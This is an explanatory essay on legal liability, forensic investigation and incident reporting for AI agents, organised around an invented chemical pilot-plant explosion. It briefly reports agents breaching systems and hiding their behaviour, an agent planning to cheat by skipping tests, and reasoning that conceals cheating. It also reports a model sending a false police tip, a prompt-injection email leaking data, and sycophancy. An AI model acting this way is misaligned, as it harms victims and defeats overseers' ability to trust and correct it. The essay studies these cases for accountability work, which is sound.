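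Abungu argues that developers are largely responsible for unpredictability because they choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and that they should not benefit in court from the surprises that result. This is a good argument when the surprise comes from the agent. At the pilot plant, the agent's proposed change was plain to see, and the surprise came from the chemistry, which no developer chose. Abungu's proposal also concerns agents that work with little or no human oversight, whereas an operator approved the change at the pilot plant.

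A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, concludes that "the AI did it" is also unlikely to persuade English courts, even without such a statute.

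In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would go further in one respect by making developers liable, without proof that they were careless, for some injuries to people who were not using the system, if the AI's conduct would have been wrongful in a human. Under that bill, the injured worker would have to show that a careful engineer would not have chosen 155 °C without a test.

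### Damage too large to pay for

Compensation works only if the defendant can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its AI system causes an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the expected damage would justify spending on prevention.

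#### The nuclear model

Governments faced this problem when they wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Under the international conventions that most European countries follow, only the plant's operator is liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. The operator must carry insurance or other financial cover. In exchange, most countries cap what it owes. Since 2022, the main western European convention has required this liability to be at least €700 million. The EU's product directive does not apply to accidents covered by these conventions.

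In the United States, each nuclear plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.

Making a single party liable spares victims from having to work out who made which mistake, and compulsory cover ensures that some money is available to compensate them. A cap on liability makes the risk insurable but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear losses above the cap. They may still bear losses without a cap if the liable party cannot pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had cover of only 120 billion yen before the 2011 disaster. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the company has needed government support to pay it.

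An AI version would have to name the single liable party. Choosing the deployer would suit the pilot plant, whose owner controls the reactor and can set the interlock, but it would give the developer less reason to fix a fault that affects every plant using the same agent. Insurance would also be harder. A reactor accident usually happens at one site, whereas one flawed update could cause trouble at hundreds of plants in the same week, and insurers have no long accident record to help them set a price.

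#### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil suggests using *punitive damages*, which American courts can award on top of compensation, to make developers pay in advance, in effect, for disasters that would bankrupt them. These damages normally require malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement for AI. They would apply when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done something far worse, and the amount would reflect the risk of that worse outcome.

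In the example above, the developer does not pay for about $99 million a year of expected damage. If the same weakness in its system also causes two small accidents a year, a court could add about $50 million to each award. The developer would then pay the full expected cost even if no catastrophe occurred. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand precautions.

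The most immediate objection to Weil's award is that it may be unconstitutional. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If each small accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's award would be 50 times the compensation. The court has also ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly everyone a catastrophe might have killed would be outside it. Some precedent does support Weil. In 1993, the court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with $19,000 of actual damage, and three justices gave weight to the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have done.

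Calculating the award is at least as difficult. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the probability would mean a tenfold error in the award. Physicists who spent months on the risk from colliders still disagreed about what their figures meant. Some disasters might also occur without smaller accidents first, just as ritonavir's second crystal form appeared without warning. A company that faces $50 million in damages for a minor accident also has a strong reason to settle quietly.

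Other scholars doubt that courts will apply foreseeability consistently enough for any such scheme to work. Abungu cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who find it unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI were unforeseeable. Weil wants judges to ask whether the developer could have anticipated the general risk. Abungu agrees but points out that Weil applies this test only to the connection between carelessness and injury, so a judge could still dismiss the case earlier by finding that the developer owed no duty.

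### Stopping an experiment beforehand

Damages would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so opponents of particle colliders asked courts to stop the machines from running. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, examines why they failed. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. A federal court in Hawaii had dismissed one suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. CERN, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the collider, is immune from lawsuits in its host countries, France and Switzerland.

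A judge who did have jurisdiction would face a harder problem. When someone asks for a temporary order to stop an activity, American judges weigh the harm from wrongly refusing the order against the harm from wrongly granting it, taking into account who is likely to win. In simplified form, the judge should stop the experiment if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and B is the cost of the delay. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion, and value each of six billion lives at $10 million, a figure in the range that American regulators use. The order is then justified if P exceeds about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The ceiling on the strangelet risk that Dar and colleagues derived from supernovae, 2 × 10⁻⁸, is slightly higher than that, so even their reassuring figure would not defeat the request. If the judge counts future generations as well, almost any probability above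 zero is enough, and anyone who can describe a way for the world to end could stop any experiment.

Expert evidence, which courts usually use to keep out fanciful claims, works badly in a case about the danger of a black hole. Johnson observes that every potential expert has a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of being swallowed by the black hole. The judge cannot check the physics independently, and the most relevant evidence would be out of reach inside the black hole.

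Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. They would consider whether the theory might be defective and whether the scientists might have made mistakes, been too credulous, neglected something, or had reasons to be biased. In effect, they would estimate the chance that the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues found to matter more than the figure in the safety report. Judges have practice at assessing conflicts of interest and careless work, but they would also have to decide how likely a disaster is if the argument fails, which is a question of physics.

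A request to keep the pilot plant at 140 °C would be much easier to decide, because the possible damage is limited and the judge could allow the higher temperature if the company first tests a sealed sample. But people can't challenge a plan they don't know about, and only the operator on duty received the agent's proposal.

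## How investigators would find the cause

After the pilot plant's vessel bursts, investigators have to find out what happened inside the reactor and why the AI agent asked for 155 °C. They can use wreckage, instrument readings and laboratory tests to explain the burst. To explain the request, they need records of the instructions and readings the agent received and the commands it sent. They also have to identify the command that changed the equipment and check how hot the reactor got. Without that link, they might know that the mixture decomposes at 150 °C and that the agent requested 155 °C, but not whether the request caused the burst.

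### Working back from an explosion

An explosion at Shell's petrochemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, on 4 June 2025 shows how the two lines can meet, although a human engineer gave the command. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) released its final report on 16 September 2026. The explosion did an estimated $95 million of damage, according to the board's web page on the case, *Accident* (2026).

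gHale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, summarises the findings. The plant has seven furnaces that turn ethane into ethylene. Shell had isolated Furnace 5 for cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves between it and a tower downstream. While staff were returning the furnace to operation, both valves were open at once. Flammable gas, which four other furnaces were producing, flowed backwards from the tower into Furnace 5, reached the lit pilot flames and exploded.

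To explain why both valves were open, the board had to look at what a process control engineer had done. The engineer, who had never performed the task before, had sent an open command to the wrong valve, and the gas ignited six minutes later. The six-minute figure presumably comes from time-stamped records in the control system. The control screen showed three nearly identical valves whose labels differed only in the last digit, and it had no confirmation prompt.

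Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the report, adds that the screen had refreshed and jumped back to the top, where the wrong valve appeared. An alarm went off when that valve moved, but its description was almost the same as the one for the correct valve. Operators expected the correct valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing.

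A command log alone would have shown that the engineer opened the wrong valve, but not why. Investigators also needed to know what was on the screen. For an AI agent, they would need the exact text and readings it received before it acted.

The board also asked why one wrong command could destroy a furnace. Shell's own hazard analyses had identified the backflow as potentially fatal. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*, Shell relied on 11 controls that depended on people following procedures, and had not set up the available engineered protection for a furnace isolated in this way. The board recommended an engineered control that prevents backflow in every mode of operation, which would work equally well against a wrong command from an AI agent.

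The CSB's page gives the time of the explosion as approximately 2:19 p.m., while gHale gives 2:21. The CSB's time may be an early estimate that was never updated. But in an accident that lasts six minutes, a two-minute error in one computer's clock could make an alarm appear to come before the command that set it off, so investigators have to compare the clocks before they can establish the order of events.

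### Tracing an earthquake to a geothermal project

Nobody doubted that the Monaca explosion had started in the furnace, but after a magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck Pohang, South Korea, in November 2017, investigators first had to establish whether human activity was involved. A nearby geothermal project had been pumping water at high pressure into hot rock more than four kilometres down, to open cracks through which water could circulate and carry up heat. The earthquake could reasonably have been natural, since a natural one of similar size had struck the neighbouring city of Gyeongju the year before.

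The timing was suggestive but not enough to establish the cause. Small earthquakes, including one slightly above magnitude 3 in April 2017, had accompanied the project's five rounds of injection, but the large earthquake came about two months after the last round.

The locations of the small earthquakes were stronger evidence. Seismologists recalculated them and found that many of the earthquakes lay on a single sloping plane that matched the fault that caused the large one. The plane also passed through one of the project's two wells, and investigators later found that well blocked at about the depth where the plane crossed it.

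There was also a known mechanism. In simplified form, a fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p)

where τ is the stress pushing its two sides past each other, σ is the stress clamping them together, μ is the friction between them and p is the pressure of water in the fault. Pumping in water raises p and so weakens the clamping.

The size of the earthquake was harder to explain. The geophysicist Arthur McGarr had proposed a limit on the strength of earthquakes caused by injection, equal to the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the volume of water added. About 6,000 cubic metres had stayed underground at Pohang, which gives a maximum magnitude of roughly 3.5, but the actual earthquake released hundreds of times more energy. The fault was already close to slipping, so the water only had to trigger the release of stress that had built up naturally, which McGarr's limit did not account for.

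A government-led research panel concluded in 2019 that the project had triggered the Pohang earthquake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *$1 billion in damages* (2025). In November 2023, a district court agreed and ordered the state to pay about 47,000 residents between 2 and 3 million won each for mental distress, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang Earthquake Compensation Ruling Totaling 100 Billion Won*. The number of claimants later reached 499,881, or 96 percent of the city's population at the time of the earthquake, the newspaper reported in *The Largest Class Action in History*.

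The Daegu High Court overturned the award on 13 May 2025. In a passage quoted in Asia Business Daily's *No State Liability for Pohang Earthquake Damages*, the court said that even if the injection had induced the earthquake, the residents had not proved negligence by officials or the institutions involved. The court also said it could not recognise a causal relationship, which in context seems to mean one between negligence and the earthquake. City leaders then delivered a letter about the case to the Supreme Court on 11 June 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City and Local Political Leaders Deliver Appeal Letter to Supreme Court*.

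The High Court's ruling therefore gives little reason to doubt the seismology. Even when investigators find the cause of an event, the people it harmed may have no claim, because they have to prove negligence separately.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

Neither Monaca nor Pohang involved an AI agent. An agent leaves additional evidence, some of which disappears within seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how quickly it disappears and advises investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. Below is a shortened version of the ranking, applied to the pilot plant.

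| Evidence | What it could help establish | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the chips running the model | The model's internal state when it chose 155 °C | New calculations overwrite it |
| Everything the model received for that decision | Whether the agent had the tested limit of 140 °C | It usually vanishes with the request unless somebody saves it |
| Messages between the agent and the equipment | What command the reactor's controller received | They vanish unless a device is recording them |
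| Logs of requests and responses | The proposal and the version of the model | Logging may be off, or the logs may expire |
| Documents the agent can search | Which process notes it could have read | Staff edit or replace them |
| Saved records of the agent's actions | The order of its tool calls, which are its requests to software or equipment | The agent's software may not keep them |
| The model itself | How it tends to respond | The developer may replace it with a new version |
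| Training data | Where that tendency came from | It lasts longest, but usually only the developer has it |

These records should also include the operator's approval and what the screen displayed when the operator gave it. An entry of only "approved" would not show whether the operator knew that 155 °C was untested.

The longest-lasting evidence is often the hardest for outsiders to get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the developer usually holds the model and its training data, which may best explain the model's behaviour, while the party first harmed has only what it managed to record. Records of inputs and outputs may also be deleted before an investigation is finished. As of 2025, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none, according to Ezell and colleagues. By comparison, the CSB took 15 months to complete its report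 on Monaca.

### What different investigators can prove

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

- *White-box access* includes the model's internals, its training data and the process that produced it. The developer normally has this. It can compare the model with an earlier version, or look for training examples that encouraged the behaviour.
- *Grey-box access* covers the system as the deployer uses it: instructions, logs, searchable documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. The pilot plant's owner would normally have this. It can reconstruct the path from an instruction to a command and rerun the parts it controls.
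- *Black-box access* covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. An outside investigator often starts here, and can show that a system behaves in a certain way but usually not why.

In an invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the developer, the firm and the regulator differ in how confidently they can explain why. The developer traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The firm reconstructs how the assistant operated and rules out some explanations, with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the behaviour was harmful and systematic but has low confidence about the cause, partly because the developer has already updated the model.

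To deal with such updates, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each action to the model version, settings and documents behind it. Otherwise, an outside investigator may study a model that was not involved in the accident. They describe their procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

The levels of access help investigators decide what to ask for, but more access to the model does not always give them a better answer. If a broken thermometer caused the accident, the plant owner could prove it without seeing inside the model, but a developer with the whole model and no plant readings could not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that investigators in real cases often have only partial access, so they might have the model but not its training data, or logs but not the instructions.

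### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues group the factors behind an AI incident into three kinds, which help investigators decide what to look for. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that passes information between the model and its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as an unclear goal, a faulty tool or false information. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent handled its inputs. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly, or carried out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to classify visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

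Factors from all three groups can contribute to one accident. Suppose the pilot plant's agent had a process note containing the 140 °C limit but proposed 155 °C anyway. Failing to apply the note would be a cognitive error. The vague instruction to raise the yield would be a contextual factor, and training that rewarded high yields without penalising untested conditions would be a system factor. Each suggests a different remedy, and the company could rewrite its instruction without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

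Public information is rarely enough to tell these causes apart. In 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor, but they could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would have needed Copilot's logs and reasoning, and documentation of its defences, to find out.

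System factors can be hard to find even for a developer with full access. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company thought the cause might be a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator who tested the changes one at a time could have missed their combined effect.

### What a log can and cannot prove

All of this assumes that the logs are reliable. A common safeguard is to link the entries with a *hash*, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if the data changes. The code for entry n is

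hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

where rₙ is the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous one and H is the function that computes the code. If somebody later changes a recorded temperature from 155 to 145, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither do those after it. Whoever controls the log could recompute them all, so the system has to keep publishing the latest code somewhere that person cannot alter it.

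Consistent codes show that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not that the record is complete. If the agent sent three commands and the recorder saved two, the codes for those two would still be consistent. In the HANSARD design by Sardianos and colleagues, recorders outside the agents' control address this by numbering everything that passes through five points, including calls to the model and to tools. If the record contains commands 412, 413 and 415, then command 414 is missing.

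Numbering the entries has limits too. It reveals a missing entry only if a later one was recorded, so a log that ends at command 413 looks the same whether that was the last command or the explosion destroyed the record of command 414. Actions that bypass the recorders, such as an operator turning a valve by hand, also leave no gap. Even a complete log can contain false readings from a broken thermometer.

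Sardianos and colleagues therefore limit what investigators may claim to what the evidence can support.

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An explanation that fits the recorded events | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that it is unaltered and complete for the channels it covers | A description of what the recorder captured |
| E2 | E1, plus replays in which removing an action makes the harm less likely | A claim about causation |
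| E3 | E2, plus independent records from separate organisations | A claim that names the person or organisation behind the agent |

The deployer largely determines, before any accident, the highest tier a finding can reach. If it has not set up sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however skilled the investigators are. HANSARD also reports separately on causation, each agent's share of responsibility, and the accountability of the people behind the agents. If a search finds no cause, the report must state the search's limits, and nobody may treat the result as clearing an agent.

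The caution is sensible, because a log that covers only one company's equipment can easily make another company look guilty. But the tiers are too strict as a general rule for accidents. If the pilot plant's owner has no sealed record, a photograph of the control screen and three witnesses' matching recollections could still be good evidence that the agent proposed 155 °C. HANSARD is also only a design, and its developers have not established whether so much recording would be affordable.

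### The agent's own explanation

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators will want to read it because it can contain clues. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests.

But written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and justified wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Training that heavily penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. HANSARD therefore keeps an agent's explanation as a lead to investigate, but not as evidence of a cause.

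The explanation is still useful if it leads to something investigators can check. Suppose the pilot plant's agent had written that the process was "tested up to 160 °C". Investigators could search everything the agent received for that number. If they found a company document that gave the interlock's limit as the tested limit, it would be good evidence of where the mistake came from. If they found none, the agent might have made up the figure or got it from an unrecorded source.

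### Running the agent again

Investigators can also give the model the same task again and see whether it makes the same choice. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the result may depend on the model version, the settings, the documents the model can search and the state of the agent's tools.

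Even with the right version, a few reruns prove little. Suppose an agent chooses 155 °C one time in ten. The chance that it never does so in 20 reruns is

(9/10)²⁰ ≈ 12%

so 20 safe answers would not show that the agent could not have made the dangerous choice. Even if it chose 155 °C every time, that would not prove that the agent had sent the command on the day.

Investigators learn more from reruns when they change one input at a time, as in the matched controls described earlier. If the agent usually chooses 155 °C with the original input, but almost never does when the tested limit of 140 °C is added, the missing limit probably influenced the choice. These reruns require the original input, which HANSARD would save in advance, along with the model version, the random settings and every output from the agent's tools.

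### Applying this to the pilot plant

Investigators at the pilot plant would start with at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decision by the agent | It received correct readings and an instruction to stay at or below 140 °C, but proposed 155 °C | Rerun the same version with the same input |
| False sensor reading | The temperature it received differs from that on a separate thermometer | Test the recovered sensor |
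| Wrong instruction | It received a wrong limit or an incomplete goal | Compare the company's drafts, emails and test reports |
| Unknown reaction | The readings agree, but the mixture heated faster than the equipment could explain | Heat a sealed sample |

Investigators' most urgent job is to save the complete input to the agent's decision, which helps them tell a bad decision from a wrong instruction. They then need to trace the command through the equipment. The agent's log might contain a request for 155 °C, the controller's log a target of 155 °C, and the heater's log the power it used. Investigators need all three logs because software can lose a command, as the coating machine's did.

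A false reading is especially dangerous if the agent and the interlock share a thermometer. Suppose it reads 15 °C too low. When the agent held the reactor at a reading of 140 °C, the mixture would be at 155 °C, and the interlock would not act until the true temperature reached 175 °C. The temperature logs would all contain the same error. The pressure record could expose it, because the vapour pressure of a known solvent rises predictably with temperature. This check works only until the decomposition starts to produce gas, which also raises the pressure.

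An unknown reaction would show up in the heat balance. If m is the mass of the mixture, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, and T is the temperature, then

m c dT/dt = Q_heater + Q_mixture − Q_cooling

where each Q is a rate of heat flow. Suppose the vessel holds 1,000 kilograms of a mixture that needs 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, and the temperature record rises by 3 °C a minute. That takes 100 kilowatts. If the heater can supply only 40, the mixture itself must be producing at least 60. If earlier tests show that the intended reaction produces no more than 10, another reaction is almost certainly under way. Heating a sealed sample could then confirm that it starts at 150 °C.

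In the invented accident, the thermometer readings would match, the heater would have followed the command, and the heat balance would point to the decomposition. Investigators would also find that the agent had been asked only to raise the yield. The physical cause would then be clear, but whether the agent made a bad decision would depend on the information it had. If it had the 140 °C limit and any warning about untested temperatures, its proposal was poor. If it had neither, the company had left out information that any careful engineer would have asked for, though an investigator might still criticise the agent for not asking.

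### If the logs burned

Suppose the fire after the burst destroyed the plant's computers. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer might still have a copy of the agent's inputs and outputs, but investigators would have to ask for it before it was deleted. If the model ran on a computer beside the reactor, there might be no copy.

Investigators could still test the chemistry by mixing a fresh sample from the same raw materials and heating it in a sealed cell, where they would find that it decomposes at 150 °C. Engineers could estimate the bursting pressure from the fragments of the vessel and show that the vent was too small. Investigators would be less sure how hot the reactor had been. An impurity in that day's batch could have made the mixture decompose at 140 °C, in which case the agent's change might not have mattered.

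The operator could testify to approving 155 °C, but would have a stake in the outcome and might not remember the exact wording on the screen. Investigators could ask the developer to run the same model version with a reconstructed instruction. If it chose 155 °C in nearly every run, the operator's account would be more believable. But the reconstruction would come largely from the company's staff, who might sincerely but wrongly remember giving the agent a limit that they had only discussed among themselves. The thermometer might have melted, so investigators could not check whether it had been reading correctly. They could then be confident that this mixture can burst this vessel, but unable to prove whether the agent, a faulty instrument or a person at the controls had overheated the mixture.

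## Who investigates, and what the developer has to do

If the pilot plant's logs burned, the developer might hold the only record of why the agent asked for 155 °C. Investigators would need the right to demand that record, and would have to do so before the developer deleted it. Federal investigators have that right after an air crash or a chemical explosion in the United States, although they cannot punish anyone. After the AI incidents of 2026, developers largely decided who could investigate.

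### Why accident investigators leave blame to the courts

In a *no-blame investigation*, investigators look for what caused an accident and how to prevent a recurrence, and leave fault and damages to the courts. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an air accident investigation. The people who know most about an accident often have the most to lose by explaining it. An engineer who expects a lawsuit, for example, has good reason to say little, and the operators of other plants with the same equipment then learn nothing.

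*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It finds that few reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A company is less likely to volunteer a report to an agency that can fine it, and the agency may prefer not to hear about accidents that make its supervision look poor.

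The American system for reporting aviation mistakes has been called the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

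The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents. It can subpoena evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board decides what to examine and what to conclude. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has similar powers to investigate chemical accidents. It can enter a plant, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. Neither board can impose a fine or order a company to change anything.

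American law also keeps both boards' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A worker injured at the pilot plant could not show a jury the CSB's finding that the vent was too small. The worker could still use the underlying pressure records and test results, but would have to pay an expert to reach the same conclusion. This burdens victims, but the justification is that franker witnesses help prevent later accidents.

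In some countries, the same agency investigates accidents and prosecutes the companies responsible. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does both for most serious industrial accidents, so a witness there may be talking to the agency that later brings the prosecution.

### Who would lead at the pilot plant

If the pilot plant were in the United States, its owner would have to report the explosion to the CSB within eight hours if it killed anyone, put anyone in hospital or did at least $1 million of damage. The rule applies to accidental releases of hazardous substances into the air, whether a person or an AI system was running the plant. The owner must name the substance and briefly describe the release, but need not mention that an AI agent was controlling the reactor.

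The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) would be the natural body to lead the investigation. It investigated a 2010 laboratory explosion at Texas Tech University, so an accident in a self-driving laboratory could also fall within its remit. But it takes on only a handful of cases a year and might pass over a small one. The White House proposed closing the board in its 2026 budget, although the board was still publishing reports that September. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, could separately fine the employer for breaking safety rules.

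The CSB can subpoena others besides plant owners, so it should be able to subpoena the agent's developer, though the developer could resist. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, argued that the CSB had no authority over the accident, and a federal appeals court did not reject that argument until 2014. An AI developer would have a weaker case, because a chemical plant clearly falls under the CSB's authority. But if the developer deletes its records after 30 days, they could be gone before even a short dispute is settled.

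In American civil cases, a company must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A developer that has not heard about the explosion has no reason to expect one, so the plant's owner or the injured worker's lawyer should write to the developer on the first day and ask it to preserve the relevant records, naming the agent, the model version and the hours of operation.

### Two breaches as a test

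Nobody has publicly traced an explosion at an industrial plant to an AI agent, so the best evidence of how such incidents would be handled today comes from breaches of computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August.

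METR's report described hundreds of agents coordinating and taking steps to hide their behaviour, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It also explained what the agents were trying to achieve, so METR must have seen internal OpenAI records that a nonprofit has no legal right to demand.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. They added that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. An investigator invited by the company will probably find its conduct harder to examine than the technical facts. A developer can benefit from letting outsiders study how its agents behaved, but it has much less reason to hand over emails about warnings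 its staff ignored.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The weakness was that OpenAI could set the limits of an inquiry into itself. Its cooperation was not a problem, since aircraft manufacturers also take part in NTSB investigations.

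Late disclosure is a separate problem. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at a security company. Anyone who kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the relevant ones almost eight weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

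It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police in early October. Because most of the delay came before detection, a deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened it very little. At the pilot plant, the owner would know about the explosion at once, but the developer might not learn for weeks that its agent had been running the reactor.

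### Would an accidental explosion have to be reported?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law lists four kinds of incident, and two of them involve a *catastrophic risk*. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

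- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The pilot plant's agent did none of these things. The explosion would not meet the definition even if it had killed 60 people in neighbouring houses. A human engineer who killed people through gross carelessness might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on the list. The word "foreseeable" could also exclude the accident, since nobody had recorded the decomposition before. However, a judge might describe the risk more broadly and find it foreseeable.

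The other two kinds of incident do not depend on a catastrophic risk. The first is death or injury that results when someone without permission accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. Nothing like that happened at the pilot plant. The second is "loss of control" of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. The law does not define loss of control. An agent that proposed a temperature and waited for approval was under control in the ordinary sense. If it had raised the temperature at night after being told to ask first, the developer would probably have to report any resulting injury.

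The law also does not cover most close calls. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same definitions, judging by the passages that Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes, so it would not cover the pilot plant's accident either. It gives the developer less time to report, 72 hours from when it determines, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The plant's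 owner would have no duty to report under the Act, because buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The definition doesn't require a crime, a weapon or loss of control, so an accidental explosion can qualify.

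Whether anyone must report such an event in the EU depends on the kind of AI. Providers of "high-risk" systems will have to, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An agent controlling a pressure vessel might count as high-risk if its failure would endanger people, although one bought separately to raise the yield might not. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed sets specific deadlines.

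| Rule | Deadline | Does the pilot plant's explosion count? |
|---|---|---|
| CSB rule for chemical accidents | 8 hours | Yes, if it causes a death, a hospital admission or $1 million of damage |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Probably not |
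| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Yes, if the agent is high-risk and the harm is serious |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm, under the voluntary code | Yes, if the agent uses such a model and the harm is serious |

The CSB rule would require the plant owner to report the explosion to the authorities quickly. The AI agent's part in it might go unreported, because the owner need not mention the agent and the developer may have no duty to report at all.

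### The October practices

Three federal agencies released a guide to handling incidents on 16 October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, which is an intelligence agency, and CISA, which deals with cybersecurity and infrastructure. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told federal agencies to use that term.

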